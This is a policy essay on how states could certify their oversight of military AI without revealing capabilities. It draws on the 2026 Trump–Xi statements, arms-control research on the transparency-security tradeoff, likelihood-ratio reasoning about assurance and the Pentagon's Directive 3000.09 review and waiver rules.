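# What a State Could Disclose to Show That It Oversees Its Military AI Without Revealing Capabilities

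## What would be certified, to whom, and why secrecy stands in the way

Military AI is the artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from decision-support software at a headquarters to weapons that select and engage targets. States that build it check it through their own rules, reviews, tests and audits, which they seldom let foreigners observe. On 19 November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. To show the other that it was keeping such a promise, either government would have to disclose something about systems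 it keeps secret.

The published versions of the promise do not match. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview at length. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither statement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", with no mention of military use. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence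 Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the Chinese readout of Xi's visit to Washington in September had almost the same phrase. She traces it to a more definite sentence from 2024, when the two countries agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

What a state would certify depends on these differences. An imaginary loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target. It can fly for an hour, its software recognises armoured vehicles, and it can strike without human approval if jamming cuts its radio link. A general orders an offensive, and a battalion launches the munition as part of it. A human was involved in launching the operation, so the munition complies with Bessent's narrower version. The broader version would also require a human to take part in the decision to strike. The phrase "under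 human control" could mean either.

### Military AI and the bodies that check it

Weapons like this one are a small part of the field. Lonergan's list of military uses includes intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office work. Even what counts as a weapon is disputed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the American rule on autonomy in weapons, applies a functional test of whether a system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, says people still apply that test mostly to drones and missiles. It argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can meet the same test, and that the definition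 should explicitly cover such software.

CSIS wants the United States to field autonomy faster, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on that aim. If a program at headquarters picks the target and sends the imaginary munition to it, a state that counts only flying hardware could truthfully report that its munition selects no targets, even though a machine selected the target.

National oversight is the set of rules, reviews, tests and audits by which a state checks its own military AI. For the munition, the process would be roughly as follows. A regulation specifies who must approve a weapon of this kind. Lawyers consider whether soldiers can use it within the laws of war. Engineers carry out test and evaluation, the trials and analysis used to find out whether a system works as intended. Senior officials approve it or send it back, auditors later check that these steps took place,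 and legislators receive reports and approve funding. Oversight continues after troops receive the weapon. An American presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires what it calls controllability, which CSIS describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action.

### Why a state might certify itself

To certify is to state formally to other governments that this oversight exists and works. The obvious alternative is inspection, in which the receiving state (the foreign government or international body that must judge the claim) sends its own inspectors. Inspectors of the imaginary munition would want its software, training images and trial records. From these they would learn what it can detect and what it misses, and few defence ministries would let an ally learn that, let alone a rival.

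Current politics supports the same conclusion. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The September summit did produce an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, both reported in the Chinese account, Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). But Lonergan notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so might lower the risk of accidental escalation. A certificate of national oversight would be another such measure.

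A state would certify its munition partly in the hope that the other side does the same. Both governments have said they worry about misjudging each other, and a Chinese position paper of 2021, which Lonergan quotes, lists "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers of military AI. If a rival believes that the munition has passed serious trials and that its owner can recall it, the rival has less reason to keep its own forces ready to fire at short notice. But a rival that believes the munition almost never errs may mistake a stray strike on a border post for a deliberate one.

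How much a state can safely disclose also depends on who receives it. An ally whose troops will fight beside the munition wants to know whether it will mistake their vehicles for the enemy's, and may already have agreements for handling secret material. A rival mainly wants to know whether the munition could start a war by accident, but its army would study anything the state disclosed. A state that sends evidence to a United Nations body for circulation among the members has to write it on the assumption that its worst enemy will read it.

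### Four things a state could claim

The weakest claim is that *rules exist*. For the munition, the state publishes a regulation that bars any weapon that can pick its own targets from reaching a combat unit until it has passed trials and a senior official has approved it. Anyone can check the text for gaps, but not whether an official has ever applied it.

A state goes further if it claims that *the rules are applied*. It might state, for example, that a particular munition running version 4 of its software completed trials in February, that a named office approved it in March, and that the first battalion received it in April. A state with sham oversight could also make this claim, but it would have to produce a file, keep the dates consistent, and rely on officials who knew the truth to stay silent. The claim doesn't show whether the officials who signed the approval had read any of the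 documents.

The claim that *the checks find faults* addresses that doubt. Suppose the testers discovered that the munition mistook farm tractors for armoured vehicles in snow. They refused to pass it, the makers retrained the software, and the troops got their weapon seven months late. This would show that the review had some power. A state would also be unlikely to invent a seven-month delay, since such delays cost money and annoy generals. A cynical state might still stage and publicise a minor failure, so the receiving state should ask how much delay and expense the fault caused.

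The last claim is that *nothing is exempt*: no other version of the munition exists in a secret programme outside the review, no commander may load untested software in the field, and no official has granted a waiver allowing a system to skip a required review. A state can support the other claims by producing a document or a case, but it can support this one only by accounting for everything it has, since a single hidden munition would make it false. The natural proof would be a complete inventory of military AI systems, which a defence ministry would be extremely reluctant to hand over. Definitions can also create exemptions that need no waiver. If the rules cover munitions but software at headquarters chooses the targets, the most important part of the system escapes review without anyone breaking a rule.

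The claims are also insufficient on their own. A state that reviewed every system and never found a fault could truthfully say that nothing was exempt, but its reviewers might still be approving systems without scrutinizing them.

Assurance is how far a disclosure should raise the receiving state's confidence that the oversight is real. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the disclosure if the oversight is real divided by its probability if the oversight is a sham. The receiving state multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. Suppose it starts at even odds, and that a state with real oversight would have a 90 per cent chance of publishing its regulation, while a state with sham oversight would have a 75 per cent chance. The ratio is 1.2, and confidence rises from 50 per cent to about 55. If the chances of releasing a credible account of the tractor fault were 30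 per cent with real oversight and 5 per cent with a sham, the ratio would be 6, and confidence would rise to about 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a short account of an embarrassing fault may provide more assurance than a long regulation.

### Why software is harder to show than hardware

When a state discloses information about its military AI, an adversary can learn about its capabilities, weaknesses or plans. It is unusually hard to limit what the adversary learns when the disclosure concerns AI.

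Inspectors can count launchers in person or by satellite, but they cannot tell by looking at a munition what software it carries. A technician can copy a program that recognises armoured vehicles to a thousand munitions in an afternoon, and two munitions that look identical may carry different programs, one that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not. If the state demonstrates the version that waits for approval, foreign inspectors learn only that it exists, not whether the munitions in the depot use it. Letting the inspectors take the program away to study would give them the capability itself and unlimited time to probe it for weaknesses.

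Outsiders struggle to judge how autonomous a weapon is even when they can watch it fight. *Defining Autonomy* reports that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U drone the closest, but also that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements may use different thresholds, but either way the airframe does not show how autonomous a drone is.

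Updates make the problem worse, since a certificate describes a system on a particular day. Suppose the enemy starts using a new camouflage pattern in May, and the army retrains the munition's software on fresh pictures. Version 5 finds the camouflaged vehicles, but only new trials could establish whether it still leaves tractors alone in snow, because the March certificate covers an older version. Wartime software can change constantly. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. According to CSIS, it grew application by application into a system with drone deconfliction, friend-or-foe identification and video analysis. The rules change too. NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. A useful certificate would therefore have to specify which versions of the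 software and the rules it covers, and what kind of change requires retesting.

Test results are the most persuasive evidence a state has and the most dangerous to release. A table from the munition's trials might show that it recognises 94 per cent of armoured vehicles on a clear day, 61 per cent in snow and 35 per cent under netting. A diplomat in the receiving state could see from these figures that the testers were careful and recorded bad results, but a military officer there could see that the state's own vehicles need more netting. If the testing state published only that the munition "met its requirements", the officer would learn almost nothing and the diplomat not much more. Arms-control scholars call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

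### The evidence on offer

States have several kinds of material they could attach to a certificate.

- Published rules set out who must approve what, including, in the American case, the senior review by top Pentagon officials that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons.
- In statements to the United Nations, governments describe their own oversight to all the other members at once.
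- Test summaries give the outcome of trials with the sensitive detail removed, sometimes to a classified annex, the secret part of a report whose main text is public.
- Audits come from offices inside the state but outside the programme, which check whether the military did what its rules require.
- Reports to legislatures exist because a law demands them, so a ministry cannot quietly stop sending them without someone at home noticing.
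- Joint tests bring experts from two countries together over a neutral model, an AI model that is no party's military system, to demonstrate how each side tests.
- An attestation is a statement by someone other than the overseen body that a claim about secret material has been checked, for example by a cleared auditor, an outside examiner whom the state has authorised to see classified files.

Most of the examples of such material come from the United States because it publishes the most, which does not prove that its oversight is better than anyone else's. A state with careful testers and a strict secrecy law could look much the same from abroad as a state with no testers. The invented figures for the tractor fault also show how little can be inferred from silence. On those figures, a state with real oversight would stay silent seven times in ten and a state with sham oversight nineteen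 times in twenty, so hearing nothing should lower the receiving state's confidence that the oversight is real only from 50 per cent to about 42.

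## What arms-control research says about disclosure and secrecy

The transparency-security tradeoff comes from research on why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive, and when both rivals do it, the balance of power often stays roughly the same, so they should prefer to agree on limits and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state could end the fear by letting its rival inspect it. They try to explain why states refuse inspection.

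### Too little or too much

Coe and Vaynman model bargaining between two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. The watcher offers a better settlement of their disputes as long as the first state doesn't arm, and withdraws the offer if it catches the first state cheating. Sometimes the watcher's own spies and satellites are enough to detect cheating. When they aren't, the first state has to admit inspectors, allow overflights or voluntarily report information. A certificate of oversight with evidence attached is a voluntary report, and Coe and Vaynman warn that such reports may let a reader infer information that was left out.

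A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, the watcher must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, and so the most the watcher can offer and later withdraw. G is what the cheater gains from success, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

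In an invented example that ignores the discount, λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The temptation is then 8, and the watcher needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating. If success is worth twice as much to the cheat, the temptation rises to 18 and the required chance of detection rises to 89 per cent.

The *security requirement* sets a ceiling on openness. Information that helps the watcher detect cheating may also help it fight. Above some level of openness, the watcher would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has seen, than to keep the deal, and it cannot commit itself to refrain. Suppose this happens once the chance of detection passes 60 per cent. In the first example, any level of openness that gives a detection chance between 33 and 60 per cent would support a deal. In the second example, no level would, because the watcher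 needs 89 per cent and the other state cannot safely allow more than 60. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness gave the watcher no military advantage, some deal would always be available, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

They test the idea on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers worried about what France would conclude, even though Britain had promised to defend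 France. The great powers did limit battleships, which take years to build and were easy for spies to count.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging example. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

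The Iraqi evidence is unusually direct because it includes captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. The broader claim is harder to assess. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how many deals the tradeoff prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the design of monitoring matters. In the Coe and Vaynman appendix, the main results still hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China.

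Unlike these deals, a certificate of oversight doesn't limit anyone's weapons. A state that cheats on a disarmament treaty may gain a decisive weapon, while a state that fakes a certificate gains a somewhat less wary rival. It therefore has less reason to cheat, so weaker evidence might be enough. But the limit on what a state can safely disclose is the same, because a table of the loitering munition's failures in snow is equally useful to an enemy whether it was disclosed for a certificate or a treaty.

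### Why AI is a hard case

The tradeoff is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the variation with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely the observer has to look. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else the observer sees while looking. They coded 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, splitting some by period to get 29 cases.

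| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space systems since 1970: no agreements |

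Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Of the five cases in it, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and that agreement has no verification. A technology can also move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s, American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were bigger and launched from well-known pads, so the United States stopped demanding inspections.

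They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but this is an extrapolation. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and their rules exclude anything that only enables or improves other weapons. They also did the coding themselves and rated the support for their theory as strong in 23 of the 29 cases.

The munition from the previous section suggests that they are still right about AI. Its image-recognition software could resemble the software that keeps a farm robot from hitting a tractor. Engineers would develop both with similar methods, run them on similar chips, and be able to convert one into the other by retraining it. Integration is just as serious a problem. If the army uses the same recognition model in its reconnaissance drones and headquarters software, admitting that the munition mistakes tractors for armour in snow would reveal a weakness in all of them.

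Certification also requires a distinction that Vaynman and Volpe did not study. The receiving state can assume the munition is military. It wants to know whether anyone tested this version and whether the official who approved it read the results, and it can't observe either from outside. Vaynman and Volpe's variables do suggest a way to disclose less sensitive information. States accepted inspection of civilian nuclear plants partly because those plants reveal little about tanks or aircraft. A state should likewise illustrate its oversight with a system that shares little software with the rest of its forces, although a foreign government might reasonably wonder whether such an isolated system is typical.

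For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, a rule that drones must stay out of a border strip can be checked because violations are visible. But the other side can respond only after the damage is done. Oversight is also behaviour, but it takes place inside a ministry, where other states cannot easily observe it.

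### The case for disclosing anyway

Writers on confidence-building measures think a disclosure can be worthwhile even if it proves little, as long as it makes rivals less likely to misjudge what they see.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warns that fear of falling behind may lead a military to cut its own tests short if it believes its rivals are fielding untested AI, and that the rivals may then do the same. Publishing how a military tests its systems could weaken that belief. CNAS proposes that states release details of the testing process without technical details of the weapons, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but does not share the reviews themselves. The paper acknowledges that a rival that learns to test properly will field AI that works better, so a government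 has to decide whether it would prefer its rivals' weapons to be reliable.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. Even developers often cannot tell how a system reached its output, and an adversary might mistake an erroneous output for a deliberate act. If a government already knew that a rival's munitions could misfire and which office had the authority to recall them, it could at least ask that office what happened before retaliating.

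Past agreements between military rivals have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972, and CNAS counts both as successes. India and China had border agreements and still fought in the Himalayas in 2020, although both sides generally avoided firearms, as the agreements required. American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. These agreements also differ considerably from disclosures about oversight. A hotline lets leaders talk in a crisis, and a captain can see whether another ship is following the rules, but a description of a testing process gives a foreign government no way to do either.

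The yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states report their own laboratories and research, are a closer precedent. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, mainly because states are unwilling to report. Some honest states also submit wrong information because their agencies are short of time or fail to coordinate. A foreign analyst who notices the mistake may suspect a lie, in which case the form reduces the trust it was meant to build.

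Puscas also asked delegates at a workshop to score possible measures for AI from 1 to 4. Publishing best practices for testing scored 3.5 for political acceptability and 3.2 for expected impact. Publishing high-level information about legal reviews of AI weapons scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Puscas infers that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes, which is what a certificate would contain. The impact scores reflect what the delegates expected and do not show that any disclosure has calmed a rival.

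How much these writers disagree with Coe and Vaynman depends on the decision a disclosure is supposed to influence. A government would want much stronger evidence before scrapping a weapon than before telephoning a rival instead of firing back. The argument that confidence-building measures can influence the second kind of decision is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Iraq fits this argument poorly, because its partial openness left the US government more suspicious of whatever remained secret.

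### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

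Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, fears a repeat with AI. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation. An inspected state worries that the monitoring data will reveal other things, such as how fast it can mobilise its computers, so it restricts the data, which leaves the other side unsure whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and worries the inspected state more. Better analytical software can make this worse, because a program that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless records.

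He illustrates the political step with cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. The effect was real, but how easily a state could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, then treated the remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to the ban.

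Disclosure should lead to demands for more disclosure more slowly with a certificate of oversight. A state can issue one alone, so no foreign legislature has to ratify it, and there is no agreed standard for opponents to raise. But if a government publishes the dates of the munition's trials and keeps the results secret, critics abroad can say that the secrecy proves the trials were a formality. If the government then releases the pass rate, they can ask for details of the failures.

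Daley's remedy is *filterability*, his term for monitoring that is itself designed to separate the compliance claim from the secret, instead of relying on an inspector's promise to ignore whatever else he sees. The inspected state must also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did roughly this for missiles. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether it is possible for AI computing against a determined state, and that some leakage is unavoidable. Later sections cover technical proposals for filtering and the inference of secrets from combined data.

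The government can disclose some facts about its oversight of the munition without revealing capabilities. For example, it could say that a named office approved version 4 before any battalion received it, which reveals nothing about what the software can detect. The tractor fault is harder to disclose, because the detail that makes the account convincing is also the weakness an enemy could use. The government could report only that testers rejected version 3 and that the repair took seven months. That would protect the secret, but a state with sham oversight could make the same statement at almost no risk.

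### Measuring assurance

The receiving state can compare such disclosures by their likelihood ratios, which the previous section introduced as multipliers for its odds. The figures here are illustrative. If 95 per cent of states with real oversight publish their rules, and 80 per cent of states with sham oversight do too, the ratio is about 1.2, and publication raises the receiving state's confidence from 50 per cent to 54. If 40 per cent of states with real oversight would make a stronger disclosure, and only 4 per cent of those with sham oversight would, the ratio is 10, and the disclosure raises confidence from 50 per cent to 91, even though most states with real oversight would not make it.

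A government's initial belief matters as well. Published rules would move a suspicious rival from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to about 12 per cent, and the stronger disclosure would move it to about 53 per cent. If the rival wants to be 90 per cent sure before it relaxes, it needs a combined ratio of 81, while a government that began at 50 per cent needs only 9. The same evidence might therefore reasonably satisfy an ally and leave a rival unconvinced.

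Analysts have to estimate these probabilities because there is no list of states known to have run sham oversight. To do so, they need to ask how many people would have to lie for a sham to produce the same disclosure, how much it would cost, and whether an outsider could catch a contradiction.

The ratios of several disclosures can be multiplied only if, among states with sham oversight, those that have made one disclosure are no more likely to make another, and the same is true among states with real oversight. If two disclosures meet this condition and each has a ratio of 10, their combined ratio is 100, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of real oversight to 99 per cent.

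Suppose the first disclosure is the defence ministry's account of the tractor fault, and the second is an auditor's summary confirming it. If the auditor copies the ministry's file, any state that has produced the account might have a 90 per cent chance of producing the summary too, whether its oversight is real or sham. The summary then has a ratio of 1, and confidence stays at 91 per cent. If the auditor has its own access to the trial records, a state with sham oversight would also have to deceive or recruit the auditor, and its chance of producing the summary might fall to 45 per cent. The summary's ratio is then 2, the combined ratio is 20, and confidence reaches 95 per cent. In general, the combined ratio is the first disclosure's ratio multiplied by the second's ratio *given that the state has already made the first*.

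By this rule, a regulation, a speech summarising it and a United Nations submission that quotes it together provide little more evidence than the regulation alone. But dependence between documents can occasionally make them stronger evidence. If two offices publish detailed accounts of the same trials, honest accounts will agree on the dates without effort, but a state faking its oversight would have to keep two invented accounts consistent. The second account may therefore be stronger evidence alongside the first than alone.

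## Published rules: the American directive on autonomous weapons

The simplest evidence a state can attach to a certificate is the text of its rules, and the fullest published example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was marked for unlimited public release. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest, no other country had published such a detailed policy at the time. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2017 without changing its substance, and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a longer text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies only to the Pentagon's own offices and commands, and so not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

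### Which weapons the directive covers

The 2023 text covers weapons from design to use in combat and classifies them by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. If an operator can step in and stop it, it is also *operator-supervised*. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only what an operator has selected, which can be an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. The imaginary loitering munition is autonomous because it can select any armoured vehicle itself.

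The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion may matter most, since it could apply to targeting software at headquarters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

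The directive covers four other kinds of weapon but exempts them from senior review. They still need testing and a legal review.

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and target equipment rather than people.
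- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt too, again only if they target equipment.
- The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is meant to be used as well as how it is built. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval, but a foreign government cannot check that they obey. The munition would not qualify for the exemption, because its makers intend it to strike by itself when jammed.

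### Who approves a weapon, and on what grounds

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. A working group advises them, with members from the Pentagon's legal, testing and AI offices, among others. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel.

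The officials must verify seven points at each stage. Some points correspond, but the second stage generally requires a demonstration where a design or plan is enough at the first.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations confirm that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
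| Time and area | The weapon stays within intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate point |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate point |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changed conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials assess performance, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
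| Operators | No separate point | Training is adequate (one point) and controls are understandable (another) |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's ethical principles | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Early research needs no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. The trade publication Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship.

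Approval also doesn't last through every update. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the approval. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this addition particularly consequential in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). If the army retrains the munition to find vehicles under a new camouflage pattern, both the algorithm and the countermeasure have changed. The Pentagon decides whether those changes are substantial, and its officials could disagree in good faith.

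### Testing, and the power to waive the review

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review. Engineers must check the weapon's hardware and software, repeatedly test its resistance to cyberattack, run trials in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and analyse any unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that it is robust and that they can reprogram it quickly with new data.

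Testing continues after the first operational trials. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order data to be collected from the system, and any later change must be tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. If an update gave the munition a new mode, such as searching for targets in pairs, that mode would need its own tests. A change in how the munition switches between modes might require new trials of the whole system.

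The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass mark. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't include any thresholds. Omitting them gives an enemy no information about how often a weapon errs, but it also means that a strict tester and a lax one could both comply with the published text.

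Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. It does not require anyone to announce a waiver, though a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress. As the directive is worded, a waiver removes the senior review and its two lists, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. A foreign government can therefore infer that senior officials did not have to check the tests of a weapon with a waiver, but not that the weapon is untested.

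### What the Pentagon says about actual reviews

In March 2019, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon spokesperson's statement that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. The publication suggested that either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or any such programmes had received waivers. In both cases, the directive's central procedure had gone unused for more than six years.

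Officials stopped giving such clear answers after the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch records that campaigners asked at a briefing on 30 January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old directive. The official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several months of similar replies. One senior expert did say that August, "We have started that [3000.09] process", but added that he didn't know how much he could discuss because "it's not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson declined to say whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapon at all, and gave no explicit reason. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported in November that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon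 was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

The position had changed little by 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, states that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has such weapons or is developing them. Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment, but also of no direct official denial.

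The most definite recent statement came in June 2026, when a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (full statement in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is hard to reconcile with the directive's 2023 text, which contains no such requirement and sets out how to approve weapons that need no operator after activation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had made the same point about the earlier version, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The official may have been describing practice, but a foreign government that relied on the statement alone would have believed in a rule that does not exist, and could discover the mistake only because the directive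 is public.

The silence provides almost no assurance, since a Pentagon that reviewed weapons rigorously could give the same answer as one that never reviewed any. The change between 2019 and 2023 is more informative because a rival might reasonably suspect that a weapon had entered the process, although officials may have adopted a uniform refusal so that later answers would reveal nothing. A state that wants to hide when its first weapon enters review has to refuse from the start, including in the years when the true answer is "none".

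### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for updating the directive. The directive must then be reviewed every year, whereas Pentagon rules had previously required officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive only once every ten years.

The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. The new text must be consistent with a policy of faster adoption that removes "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and with requirements that AI systems be reliable and controllable and that no company be able to disable a system the forces depend on. The memorandum does not mention the senior review or the power to waive it, but it does limit a different kind of waiver. If an agency wants to keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly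 acted against the AI policy, the exception can last at most a year, and the agency's head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. An updated directive could set similar limits on waivers for weapons, but the memorandum does not require this.

People who know the subject disagree about how worrying the rewrite is. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast, and wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what the update would include. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should legislate on the human role in decisions to use force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief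 responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, urged Congress to write the revised rules into law once the Pentagon issued them.

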